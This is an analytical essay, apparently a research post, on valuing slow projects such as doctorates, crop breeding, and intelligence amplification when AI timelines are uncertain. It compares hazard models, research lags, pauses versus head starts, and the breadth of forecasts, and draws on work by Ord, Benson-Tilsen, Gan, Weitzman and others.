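Suppose the person would do one unit of good a year for 40 years without the doctorate, and the doctorate removes the first six years. With an annual hazard of 12% for six years and 6% after that, the full career is worth 10.5 units and the shortened one 6.3. The delay leaves about 60% of the value, and the break-even multiplier falls to about 1.65.

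A doctorate is also rarely a pure delay. Students do research, and some produce important results in their second year. People who skip the doctorate often spend their first years in a job learning the basics too. Some careers require the degree, so skipping it means choosing a different career, not starting the same one six years earlier. The adviser thought that how well a person suited a particular doctorate could easily matter more than the forecast. That is a good reason not to apply the 45% to everyone, but the forecast is still relevant. As the expected date gets closer, the multiplier rises, and fewer people suit a doctorate well enough to justify doing one.

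The adviser's figures fit Metaculus's question about the first "weakly general" AI system, an easier milestone than the one in its question about the first general AI system. At one point the median forecast for the easier milestone was January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. In June 2026 the median was June 2028, and by October it was September 2027, only two months later than in the adviser's calculation. Almost four years had passed since that calculation, so the wait until the median date had shrunk from four and a half years to less than one.

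Metaculus's October forecast gives a 25% chance that the easier milestone came before 23 September 2026, a date already in the past, and a 25% chance that it will come after 1 November 2029. Under the adviser's assumptions, someone who now delayed their career by three years would keep about a third (25/75) of its value. A six-year delay would leave even less, so a doctorate of that length would have to more than triple the person's later impact to make up for the delay.

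The result is different for the harder milestone, whose median moved from February 2033 in the June forecast to November 2030 in the October one. If the hazard is roughly constant between the published dates, a six-year delay would have left about 54% of a career's value under the June forecast and about 40% under the October one. The break-even multiplier therefore rose from 1.9 to 2.5.

The harder milestone is probably more relevant, because a weakly general system would not necessarily make a researcher useless. The adviser thought it very unlikely that all later work would be worthless. Forecasters on the same site expect a median of 28 months between a weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, with a one in four chance of more than 117 months. A student who expects to remain useful during that time should give those years some value.

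### Benefits that build up over decades

The slow project in the example goes from no benefit to its full benefit all at once. Real benefits usually build up gradually, and some projects grow by attracting people who then attract others. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to give part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later, it had more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

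Growth like this can outpace the hazard. If a project's yearly benefit doubles every five years and its survival probability halves every ten, the expected yearly benefit still doubles every ten years, so later years add more to the total than earlier ones for as long as the growth lasts. Ord's example is a success, though, and most new organisations never grow like that, so a planner who puts steady growth into b(t) should have a reason to expect it.

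Agricultural economists have much better data on how benefits build up. *Research Lags Revisited* (Alston, Pardey and Ruttan, 2008) describes how breeders usually develop a new crop variety. They spend at least several years crossing parent plants, growing the seeds in trials and selecting the best plants. They then spend several more years testing the selected varieties and producing enough seed to sell. The variety yields no benefit for the first 5 to 10 years.

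Farmers adopt a new crop variety gradually as they find out whether it suits their land, and the benefits peak 15 to 25 years after the research began. The benefits continue for another ten years or more, until pests and diseases adapt to the variety or a better one replaces it. Varieties bred from the original may still provide some of the benefit after that.

The same paper summarises a study of US agriculture as a whole, which compared productivity in individual states from 1949 to 2002 with public spending on research and farm advice going back to 1890. The results favoured a lag of at least 35 years and up to 50, with the largest effect around year 24. In *R&D lags in economic models*, Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025) tested a 50-year lag against the main alternatives and again preferred it.

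Earlier work at the University of Wisconsin is consistent with this. UW–Madison CALS, the university's agricultural college, quotes the economist Jean-Paul Chavas as saying that public research has its major effect 15 to 25 years after the spending, while the effect of private research peaks after 5 to 10 years.

Studies of industrial research often assume instead that research has its greatest effect immediately and then loses about 15% of its value every year. Alston, Pardey and colleagues argue in *Slow Magic* (2023) that this assumption leaves out the years it takes to create a technology, bring it to market and persuade people to use it. They think it is a mistake for industry as well as farming.

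The choice between these models matters a great deal when the forecast event may arrive before a project has fully paid off. The table below applies a constant hazard, with a median arrival time of ten years, to three benefit streams. The crop variety's benefits start in year 8, peak in year 20 and end in year 35. The benefits of public farm research start in year 7, peak in year 24 and end in year 50. Both streams rise and fall in straight lines, which simplifies the published curves.

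| Benefit stream | Share of the benefit due before year 10 | Share left after weighting by survival probability |
|---|---|---|
| Usual industrial model, losing 15% a year from the start | 80% | 70% |
| New crop variety | 1% | 25% |
| US public farm research | 1% | 18% |

A planner who applied the industrial model to farm research would expect to keep 70% of the benefit, whereas the measured lag implies 18%. The long lag reduces the project's value, but treating the median as a deadline would greatly understate it, counting only 1% of the benefit.

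Whether 18% is enough depends on how large the research's benefits were relative to its cost. Wang and colleagues estimate that each additional dollar spent on US agricultural research brings $18 in benefits. Even if the event made all later benefits worthless, leaving only 18% of the total, each dollar would still bring about $3 in benefits.

The ratio of 18 is uncertain because it depends on the lag the researchers chose. In an earlier review of the evidence, Alston and colleagues found that studies with shorter lags tended to report higher rates of return. They also quote the economist Zvi Griliches, who advised researchers in 1979 to assume a reasonable shape for the lag, since the data could not be expected to settle such fine questions. The estimates also come from a century without anything like transformative AI. If AI tools sped up plant breeding before the forecast event, the benefits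 would come earlier and more of them would survive, although farmers would still need several growing seasons to learn whether a new variety suited their land.

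## The value of finishing a long project sooner

The calculations so far include everything a project delivers. That is the right figure for a funder who decides whether the project exists, but most people who work on a long project have less influence. A geneticist who joins a field with hundreds of laboratories will probably not be the reason it succeeds. The others would reach the same result later without her, so her contribution is how much sooner the result arrives.

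Let c2 be the completion time without her and c1 the earlier completion time with her. The project still has a single payoff, B. If the event comes before c1, the project is too late even with her help. If it comes after c2, the project would have been in time anyway. Her work changes the outcome only if the event falls between the two dates, so

Speed-up value = B × [F(c2) − F(c1)]

If nobody else would ever have finished the project, she can claim its whole value, B × S(c1).

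The value of finishing a project two years sooner depends on how likely the forecast event is to come in those two years. Under the bell-shaped forecast with a median of ten years and a standard deviation of five, moving completion from year 13 to year 11 is worth 15% of the payoff, because the event has a 15% chance of coming between those dates. Moving it from year 3 to year 1 is worth about 4.5%, and from year 25 to year 23 only 0.3%. Hurrying therefore adds little if the project will almost certainly be in time or almost certainly be late. In Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, 35% of the probability falls between January 2029 and January 2033 and 13% in the four years after that, so bringing a project forward by four years is worth nearly three times as much if it was due in January 2033 as if it was due in January 2037.

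When a project delivers benefits year by year, finishing it sooner moves all of them earlier. The slow project in the earlier example delivered one unit a year from year 15 to year 45 and was worth 4.5 units. If it ran from year 20 to year 50 instead, it would be worth 3.2 units, so finishing development five years sooner is worth 1.3 units. Without the event or ordinary discounting, the five years would make no difference, since the project would deliver its 30 units either way. For a vaccine that people keep using until the event, finishing sooner adds years of use, each weighted by the survival probability for that year.

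One person's effect on the completion time is harder to estimate. Suppose 50 researchers need 20 years, which makes 1,000 researcher-years of work. Someone who joins for two years brings the end forward by 2/50 of a year, or about two weeks. This assumes the work can be divided freely, which is often false. For example, adding researchers can't make the first children born using a new reproductive technology grow up faster. Speeding up one step helps only if the rest of the project was waiting for it. But someone who starts a neglected piece of work years before anyone else would have may save years.

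### Benson-Tilsen's model

tsvibt, the name under which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen blogs, applied this reasoning in 2022 to a plan with two parts. First, someone develops a method of amplifying human intelligence. Then the amplified people work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI act as its makers intend. The post estimates how much the risk of an AI catastrophe falls if the method exists in, say, five years instead of ten.

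For the first 20 years after the method exists, the amplified people have no chance of solving alignment. They must then complete ten successive stages of inquiry. Each stage takes two years on average and is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has already lasted. The total length of the ten stages follows an Erlang distribution. On average, the plan takes 40 years from the creation of the method, with a standard deviation of a little over six years and a 93% chance of finishing within 50. The post models the catastrophe with the flat 5% hazard described earlier.

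Since the duration is uncertain, there is no single c1 or c2. Let g(x) be the probability density that the plan takes x years, and let s1 and s2 be the earlier and later dates at which the method might exist. The gain is a double integral:

Gain = ∫ g(x) [ ∫ f(u) du ] dx, with u running from x + s1 to x + s2

For a given duration x, the inner integral is the probability that the catastrophe falls between the early finish and the late one, F(x + s2) − F(x + s1). The outer integral averages that probability over the plan's possible durations.

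| Method exists in | Instead of in | Reduction in the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 years | 0.023 |
| 5 years | 15 years | 0.042 |
| 10 years | 15 years | 0.018 |
| 10 years | 20 years | 0.032 |

The first figure is 0.0236 before tsvibt truncates it, so the gain is about 2.4 percentage points. tsvibt also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that starting n years sooner cuts the risk by n/2 or n/3 per cent. For five years this gives 2.5 or 1.7 points, close to the calculated values.

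In a simpler forecast from the same post, the catastrophe has a 1% chance of falling in each of the next 100 years, as seen from today. Any five-year window within the century contains 5% of the probability, so starting five years sooner cuts the risk by five percentage points whether the plan finishes in year 30 or year 80. Under a constant hazard, later windows contain less of the probability, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on when the plan finishes.

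### Separating the head start from the plan

With a constant hazard, the double integral splits into two factors that anyone can check by hand. Write λ for the continuous rate, which is 0.0513 here. Then F(t) is 1 − e^(−λt), and the inner integral becomes e^(−λx) × (e^(−λs1) − e^(−λs2)). The second factor does not depend on how long the plan takes, so it comes out of the average:

Gain = (e^(−λs1) − e^(−λs2)) × ∫ g(x) e^(−λx) dx

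The remaining integral is the probability that a plan that had its method today would finish before the catastrophe. The 20-year minimum contributes a factor of 0.95^20, or 0.358. Each stage contributes a factor of 1 / (1 + 2λ), or 0.907, so the ten stages together contribute 0.907^10, or 0.377. The project term is therefore 0.358 × 0.377, or about 0.135.

The head start from year 10 to year 5 contributes 0.774 − 0.599 = 0.175, and multiplying this by the project term, 0.135, gives tsvibt's first result. The head start from year 15 to year 10 contributes only 0.135 (equal to the project term by coincidence), and the same multiplication gives 0.018. It is worth less because the catastrophe has had five more years to occur before the plan starts.

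Splitting the sum also shows how much a contributor would exaggerate by taking credit for the whole plan. The plan has an 8.1% chance of finishing in time if the method exists in ten years, and a 10.4% chance if it exists in five. Someone who made the method arrive five years sooner but took credit for the whole plan would claim 10.4 percentage points instead of 2.4.

### Uncertain durations and overruns

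Under a constant hazard, uncertainty about the completion time makes a long project more attractive if the average stays the same. A plan that takes exactly 40 years has a project term of 0.129, slightly below tsvibt's 0.135. If a single stage averaging 20 years replaced the ten stages, the total would still average 40 years but vary much more, and the term would rise to 0.177. The five-year head start would then be worth 3.1 points.

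This happens because the survival curve is steeper at first, so an early finish adds more than an equally long delay takes away. Finishing in year 30 instead of year 40 raises a plan's chance of being in time from 13% to 21%, while slipping to year 50 lowers it only to 8%. tsvibt's stages are also independent, so quick ones tend to make up for slow ones. If the same obstacle slowed all ten stages, the total time would vary more.

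But delays in large projects usually move the average too. NASA once planned to launch the James Webb Space Telescope in 2007, and it launched in December 2021. One telescope doesn't establish a typical rate of delay, but we can calculate how a moderate overrun would affect tsvibt's plan. If every duration were 1.5 times as long, the minimum would be 30 years and each stage would average three years. The project term would drop from 0.135 to 0.051, and the gain from having the method in five years instead of ten would drop from 2.4 points to 0.9, a reduction of more than 60%.

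The dates when the method appears might also slip. If both stretch by the same factor, the choice is between 7.5 and 15 years, and the gain recovers slightly, to 1.1 points, because the head start is also longer.

Speed still matters just as much relative to the value of the plan. At a 5% annual hazard, a five-year head start multiplies the plan's chance of being in time by 1.29, whether the plan takes 20 years or 60. Preventing a five-year overrun has the same effect. For a manager who can't start earlier, avoiding later delays may be the cheaper way to gain those years.

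### Forty years instead of fifty

Benson-Tilsen made the argument again in 2026 in *New cause area*, a forum post on amplifying human intelligence. He argues that a way out in 40 years instead of 50 would still cut the risk substantially, even for someone whose median for AGI is less than 15 years away. With those dates fixed, the gain at a 5% annual hazard is 0.95^40 − 0.95^50, or about 5 percentage points. At 10%, which he considers an extremely aggressive forecast, it is about 1 point.

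One commenter on *New cause area* found this partly convincing but objected that on shorter timelines "the argument loses most of its force". The arithmetic supports this objection, since doubling the hazard from 5% to 10% divides the gain by more than five. The gain shrinks by an even larger factor for the 2022 plan, which finishes a little later on average.

| Hazard per year | Median arrival | No event by year 40 | Gain from finishing in year 40 instead of 50 | Gain in the 2022 model, method in 5 years instead of 10 |
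|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 67% | 6.4 points | 3.1 points |
| 2% | 34 years | 45% | 8.2 points | 3.9 points |
| 3% | 23 years | 30% | 7.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 13% | 5.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 1.5% | 1.0 point | 0.4 points |

Both gains are highest at a hazard of about 2%. At 1%, the rescue would probably be in time even if it took 50 years, so there is less reason to hurry. The value of the rescue keeps rising as the hazard falls, from 13 points at 5% to 67 points at 1%. A later forecast therefore does not always increase the value of a contribution that only speeds up the work.

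The commenter is right about the relative size, but that alone doesn't support the conclusion. Reducing a risk to everyone alive by one percentage point is still a large gain if the ten years take few resources to obtain. Whether anyone should hold a forecast as early as a 10% hazard implies is a separate dispute.

### Correcting for the assumptions

All these figures assume that the completed plan works and that catastrophe is otherwise certain. tsvibt acknowledges both assumptions and advises readers to scale the results down. The realistic gain is the calculated gain multiplied by p, the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe without the plan, and by q, the probability that the completed plan would prevent it. The hazard then applies to the arrival of AI capable of causing the catastrophe, since that AI may turn out to be safe if p is below 1.

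Estimates of p range from 5% to 75%. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of slowing AI down, takes the 75% figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also cites 25% from the forecasting group Samotsvety, for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the 75% estimate is conditional on AI development going through its most dangerous period at full speed, so it should be higher than estimates without that condition.

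For q there is nothing as good as a survey. The table uses 50% only to show the size of the correction.

| Chance of catastrophe without the plan | Gain from having the method five years sooner, if the plan has a 50% chance of working |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.9 points |
| 25% | 0.3 points |
| 10% | 0.12 points |
| 5% | 0.06 points |

With eight billion people at risk, 0.3 percentage points is about 24 million lives in expectation. A researcher who brought the same plan forward by two weeks would save roughly 170,000 lives in expectation. Each total is a very small probability multiplied by a very large number, and would be 90% smaller if q were 5% instead of 50%.

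q could be low because amplified people may fail to solve the problem or choose to work on something else. Some might join the companies that build AI and bring the catastrophe forward. The same commenter on *New cause area* fears that enhanced people could be dangerous, since people act on tribalism and bias as well as reason. If the plan can do harm, that harm needs its own estimate, separate from the probability of success.

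The value of p also has to fit late arrival dates, because in tsvibt's model the head start matters only if dangerous AI arrives several decades from now. Someone who expects decades of ordinary safety research to make AI safer by then should use a lower p than they would for AI that arrives in 2030.

The model's assumption of independence is harder to correct, because the error can go in either direction. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast track with a 10% annual hazard or a slow track with a 2% annual hazard. If the plan takes 40 years on both, having the method in five years instead of ten gains 0.4 percentage points on the fast track and 3.9 on the slow one, or 2.1 on average. If AI tools shorten the plan to 30 years on the fast track, the gain there rises to 1.0 point, but the average rises only to 2.4. Even if the tools did everything except raise the children, cutting the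 plan to 20 years on the fast track, the average would be 3.4.

Delays on the slow track could reduce the gain more, since a long recession or a war might hold up biology as well as AI. If the plan took 60 years on the slow track and 40 on the fast one, the average gain would fall to 1.5 points, because nearly all of the value comes from the slow track. The futures in which AI speeds up laboratory work therefore matter least to a project this long.

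Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody else would have sped up the project. If another funder would have brought the method forward from year ten to year seven anyway, the first funder moves it only from year seven to year five, and the gain before correcting for p and q is 1.0 point instead of 2.4. In a neglected field, the calculation may instead understate the gain, which rises to 3.2 points if there is a 10% chance that nobody else would ever have developed the method. tsvibt also concedes that readers may doubt whether anyone could speed up this kind of plan by five or ten years.

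### A year sooner or a year's pause

Benson-Tilsen also argues that if there is only one long-term solution, completing it a year sooner is worth as much as extending a pause in AI development by a year.

The plan succeeds if it is completed before the danger arrives. A pause that delays every possible arrival date by a year therefore has the same effect on the probability of success as completing the plan a year sooner, whatever the forecast looks like. This holds as long as the pause begins early enough, stops the danger from advancing while it lasts, and doesn't slow the plan itself.

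Some campaigns seek a delay of much more than a year. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, describes a plan that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. If that plan pushed every arrival date back by ten years, a version of tsvibt's plan that gets its method in year ten would have a 13.5% chance of finishing in time instead of 8.1%. Without the delay, tsvibt's plan would need the method today to have a 13.5% chance.

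But AI safety depends on more than one project. In the same Axios article, Kokotajlo argues that delaying superintelligence gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it poses. A year's pause gives all of these projects more time, while a faster biology laboratory helps only its own. Anyone who thinks that other projects might succeed should therefore value the pause more highly.

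Gan's model helps with the harder question of whether a pause stops the danger. It covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the model, a pause stops the part of the hazard that comes from each step to a more capable model, but the rest, which comes from operating existing models, continues. Meanwhile, safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard each month.

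Gan sums the hazard over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.386 and the probability is 75%. A 12-month pause at the start gives researchers time to cut the later hazard to 0.493, but the wait adds 0.018. H is then 0.511 and the probability is 40%.

These figures let us test Benson-Tilsen's claim directly. If researchers had begun a year earlier and already had the same knowledge when the 18 months began, they would not have needed a pause, H would be 0.493, and the probability would be 39%. The earlier start is worth 36 points, almost the same as the 35 from the pause.

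The value of a month's worth of extra knowledge and the value of a one-month pause diverge as AI becomes more capable. At the start, a one-month pause cuts H by 0.117, which reduces the probability of catastrophe by about three percentage points. By month 15.9, a one-month pause no longer reduces H, because the extra knowledge lowers H by about 0.08 but running the current models for another month raises it by the same amount. After that, a pause increases the risk. If safety research provides no protection at all, a pause only adds exposure, even at the start.

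In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) examines labs that slow down throughout instead of stopping. At the speed of three racing labs, one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard by 0.083. Without any learning from safety research, delay increases the hazard at every speed Gan considers. Both papers use the same underlying model, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

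Gan also assumed the 35-point fall. Gan took the 75% and the 40% from the AI Futures Project, then chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would produce exactly that fall. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not estimates. The model is more informative about when a pause helps than about how much it helps.

Gan's 35 points also can't be compared directly with tsvibt's figures, because each describes a year gained in different circumstances. Around year ten, making the method available one year sooner is worth about 0.4 points in tsvibt's model, before any correction for p and q. Gan's pause comes just before an 18-month period with a 75% risk, and it helps research that can use the time immediately. tsvibt's plan needs decades, and the catastrophe will probably come before it finishes. For someone who accepts Gan's inputs and could obtain a year's pause at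 the right moment, speeding up a 40-year plan by a year would be a poor substitute.

If safe superintelligence could cure most diseases, a year's pause would also delay those cures by a year, whereas faster work on a rescue plan would not. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today and points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year.

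In Bostrom's model, the best length of delay depends on how quickly safety improves. It is longest when progress is fairly slow, because rapid progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress means that waiting gains too little. Bostrom also summarises an earlier model by Binder, in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard. If another year of research would remove 5% of the remaining risk and waiting carries a 1% risk of some other disaster, it is worth waiting. An advocate of a long pause therefore has to say what work will make the later years safer, and a plan like tsvibt's is one possible answer.

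A pause also requires rivals to agree, and their agreement may become harder to maintain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a scenario in which a follower needs 12 months to catch up when the pause begins, but less than six after two years of full compliance. Inspectors then have less time to discover a breach before the follower catches up. A laboratory that works faster on human biology needs no such agreement, and it keeps the year it has gained even if the pause collapses.

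## How the late end of the forecast decides the result

The slow project in the earlier example yields nothing for 15 years and then one unit a year for 30 years. It was worth 4.5 units under a constant hazard with a median of ten years, but other forecasts with that median give very different values.

One forecaster may be fairly sure that the event will come within a few years of the median. A normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with a standard deviation of three years describes this belief. Another may have very little idea when the event will come. A log-logistic distribution with shape 1 suits that forecaster better. If m is the median, its survival probability is

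S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/m)

The table shows the value of each project, slow and quick, under all three forecasts. The quick project yields one unit a year from year 1 to year 6.

| Forecast with a ten-year median | 10th to 90th percentile | No event by year 15 | No event by year 45 | Slow project | Quick project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 3 years | 6 to 14 years | 5% | almost 0% | 0.06 | 4.9 |
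| Constant hazard | 1.5 to 33 years | 35% | 4% | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Log-logistic, shape 1 | 1 to 90 years | 40% | 18% | 7.9 | 3.7 |

From the first row to the last, the slow project's value rises by a factor of about 130, while the quick project loses less than a quarter of its value. The constant hazard and the log-logistic forecast are similar in the early years, giving the event a 29% and a 33% chance, respectively, of arriving within five years. But the chance that the event has still not happened by year 45 is four times as high under the log-logistic forecast as under the constant hazard, and arrivals after that year account for 5.5 of the slow project's 7.9 units of value.

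### Filling in the curve from a median

A planner who knows only a forecast's published median may estimate the rest by assuming a constant hazard, because that requires no other number. With Daniel Kokotajlo's median of four years, this gives a probability of 0.5^(25/4), or 1.3%, that arrival is more than 25 years away. His own forecast gives 10%, nearly eight times as much. The error is larger for Toby Ord, whose median is 12 years. He gives a 10% probability that arrival is more than 100 years away, while a constant hazard gives 0.3%.

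With a four-year median and a constant hazard, the slow project is worth 0.43 units. Kokotajlo gives at least a 10% chance that the event has not happened by year 25, so on his forecast the ten units due between years 15 and 25 are worth at least 1.0, even without counting later payoffs. A log-logistic curve with shape 1.2 matches both his median and his 10% at year 25. It also gives a 23% chance that the event comes after January 2037, close to his 24%. On that curve the slow project is worth 2.7 units, about six times the constant-hazard figure.

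A constant hazard can also overstate the chance of a late arrival. In early 2025, Dario Amodei thought a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. A constant hazard with a median of two years would have left about a 13% chance of a later arrival, which is too high for "almost certainly". A planner should therefore look for a second published point, preferably near the date when the project delivers.

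### Not knowing the hazard

One reason for a fat tail, meaning a lot of probability on very late dates, is that forecasters don't know how hard the problem is. Suppose a forecaster believes that the hazard is constant but can't tell whether it is 2% or 10% a year, and gives each an even chance. The average hazard is 6%, and a flat 6% leaves an 8% chance of no event by year 40. The forecaster's actual survival probability is

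S(40) = 0.5 × 0.98^40 + 0.5 × 0.90^40 = 0.5 × 0.446 + 0.5 × 0.015 = 0.23

The 23% survival probability comes almost entirely from the 2% hazard. Averaging the hazards first gives too low a figure, because a high hazard can't push the survival probability below zero and so can't offset the chance of survival under the low hazard. The slow project is worth 9.2 units under the mix of hazards and 5.4 under a flat 6% hazard.

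| Years without the event | Survival, even mix of 2% and 10% | Survival, flat 6% | Chance that the hazard is 2% | Chance of the event in the next year, under the mix | Median remaining wait, under the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 6.0% | 13.6 years |
| 10 | 58% | 54% | 70% | 4.4% | 20.3 years |
| 20 | 39% | 29% | 85% | 3.2% | 26.9 years |
| 40 | 23% | 8% | 97% | 2.3% | 32.8 years |

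The uncertainty has to concern something that stays the same from year to year. If a new coin toss set the hazard at 2% or 10% each year, good and bad years would average out, and the survival curve would be exactly the same as with a constant 6% hazard. Uncertainty about whether AI needs one more discovery or ten therefore fattens the tail much more than uncertainty about whether next year will be a good one for chip factories.

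### Weitzman's lowest rate

Weitzman (1998) made this argument about interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*. He considered projects that pay off over centuries, such as measures against climate change. Nobody knows how productive capital will be by then. He imagined one future in which a "photon-based technology" makes growth faster than ever, and another, crowded and polluted, in which people find growth disappointing. These futures imply very different discount rates.

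Weitzman showed that an analyst should average discount factors (the present value of a dollar paid at a given date), not rates, over the possible futures. The effective rate at any date is then a weighted average of the possible rates, where each rate's weight is its probability multiplied by its discount factor. Compounding shrinks the discount factors of high-rate futures fastest, so those futures lose weight and the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible rate. Since a constant hazard works like a discount rate, the next-year chance in the table falls from 6.0% towards 2% for the same reason. Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014), in *Declining Discount Rates*, trace the use of falling rates in public policy back to Weitzman's proof, and Britain and France have adopted them.

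Weitzman's low rate applies only when comparing one distant date with another. If everyone agrees on the rate for the near future, the payoff must still be discounted at that rate for those years. For example, suppose the hazard is known to be 6% for ten years and then turns out to be either 2% or 10%. The chance of no event by year 40 is 16%, compared with 23% if the uncertainty starts today.

### Why the wait can lengthen

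In the last column of the table, the median remaining wait grows from 13.6 years to 32.8 while nothing happens. Under a known constant hazard, it would never change. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains the difference with a radioactive isotope whose half-life an observer doesn't know. Every hour without a decay is evidence that the half-life is long, so the observer's estimate rises even though the isotope hasn't changed. Ord notes that the mathematics is identical to Weitzman's.

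If every hazard between zero and some maximum K is equally likely, the averaged survival curve is

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

After a long time, this is close to 1/(Kt), which halves whenever t doubles. The median remaining wait is then about as long as the wait so far.

The log-logistic forecast in the first table can arise in the same way. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, studied how to value a reward that might be lost before it arrives. In his model, described in the blog post *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018), the unknown hazard has an exponential distribution, so small hazards are more likely than large ones. The average survival curve is then exactly 1 / (1 + kt). *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* uses this result to explain why people may reasonably discount distant rewards less steeply than near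 ones. When k is 0.1, the curve is the log-logistic curve with a median of ten years. A forecaster who believes the hazard is constant and expects it to be about 10% a year, but is very unsure of that figure, therefore arrives at the widest of the three forecasts. After ten years without the event, this forecaster's median remaining wait is 20 years, and after 30 years it is 40.

The median remaining wait stops lengthening in two cases that matter for AI. In the first, the hazard definitely exceeds some minimum, so the curve eventually behaves like a constant hazard at that minimum. With a minimum of 2%, the wait never exceeds 34.3 years. In the second, the hazard grows exponentially. Ord finds that this removes the fat tail, while growth as a power of time does not. If the hazard doubles every five years from an unknown starting level, equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some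 maximum, the wait settles at about five years.

The table also assumes that the forecaster learns nothing except that the event has not happened. AI forecasters learn much more than that each year, and recently what they learned has mostly moved their dates closer. In the survey of AI researchers that Ord cites in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, forecasts shortened by about 30% between 2022 and 2023.

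### Ord's case for a broad forecast

Ord gives two reasons why everyone should spread their AI forecast over a wide range of dates. First, well-informed people still disagree. They come from different fields and rely on evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge. Anyone with a narrow forecast must think it very unlikely that a rival sees things more clearly, even though an equally able rival should do so about half the time.

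Ord's second reason is that most of these experts' own forecasts are broad. In the leading estimates that Epoch AI compiled in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Ord also compares forecasts that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil made that year for a single event, AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves overlapped a good deal. He says one "could do a lot worse" than averaging the three. Since then, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's earlier.

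Averaging experts' curves works like averaging hazards. The expert with the latest forecast supplies most of the tail, so the value of a slow project depends largely on the weight given to that expert. Equal weights are reasonable for three experts who have studied the question equally well and formed their views separately. But forecasters read each other's work, and in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worries that many people in the field defer to others. That would make similar forecasts less informative than they look. He is worried about forecasts of an early date, but copying could bunch forecasts around any date.

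Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, says that his median estimate for the arrival of superintelligence is decades away after he talks to Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after he talks to Kokotajlo. Someone in that position would do better to average the two probability distributions than to plan around the one from the more recent conversation.

### Benson-Tilsen against confident short forecasts

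In *Views on when AGI comes*, Benson-Tilsen gives AGI a 3 to 10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years and a further 40 to 45% in the 45 years or so after that. His median is around 2075, and he expects a long tail after it because civilisation might collapse, AGI might be extremely hard to build, or countries might agree not to build it for a long time. He stresses that these figures are little more than guesses. Taken at face value, they make the slow project worth about 23 of its 30 units. The 5% hazard in his model of intelligence amplification was therefore a concession to people who expect AI much sooner than he does.

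In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debates Demski, who gives about a 60% chance of such AI by 2030. Benson-Tilsen puts the chance that the main AI companies' current work leads to it by then at under 4%. He argues that a general intelligence probably needs several new algorithmic ideas, and that nobody has strong evidence that researchers already have most of them. Without such evidence, he thinks the forecast should spread over many decades. Most researchers never have an idea of this kind, and freeing up their time by automating their programming would not make the ideas come ten times as fast. He accepts that AI tools will speed up the relevant research somewhat, but they will probably not much more than double its pace.

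When language models turned out to be surprisingly capable, people concluded that the models were surprisingly intelligent. He thinks people should also have concluded that the tasks needed less intelligence than everyone had thought. When a person talks fluently about an area of mathematics, listeners can infer that the person could use its ideas in an unfamiliar setting, but he thinks they can't infer this about a language model.

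Later evidence has weakened part of that argument. In the debate, Demski agreed that models performed poorly on truly novel problems and made basic errors in original proofs. An AI system has since disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about unit distances, by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. A human had posed the question, so the result doesn't show that AI can invent a new branch of mathematics. But a forecaster who relied on models being unable to produce new proofs should now expect AI sooner.

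### The case for a thin tail

Many arguments for an early median don't support a thin tail. Benson-Tilsen quotes Carl Shulman, who argues that the yearly chance of AI is unusually high now because companies are increasing computing power so quickly that they are passing through many of the amounts AI might need. If they pass through all of those amounts without success, the yearly chance should fall.

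Demski thinks investment in computing can't keep growing at its present rate beyond 2030 without something extreme happening. He says the yearly chance of superintelligence "plummets" if it hasn't arrived by then, partly because growth would slow and partly because the failure would be evidence against current methods. Suppose superintelligence had a 60% chance of arriving in the first five years, and the chance then fell to 3% a year. The slow project would be worth 5.8 units, more than under the constant hazard with a ten-year median. Under a constant hazard that also gave 60% in five years, it would be worth 0.35 units. If the chance fell only to 15% a year after the first five years, it would be worth about 0.5 units.

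Changing the 60% chance of an event by 2030 matters less than changing the forecast for later years. Using Benson-Tilsen's 4% instead would raise the chance of no event by 2030 from 40% to 96%, which multiplies the value of anything delivered later by 2.4 if the two men agree about the years after 2030. The difference between 3% and 15% in those later years changes the slow project's value by a factor of 12.

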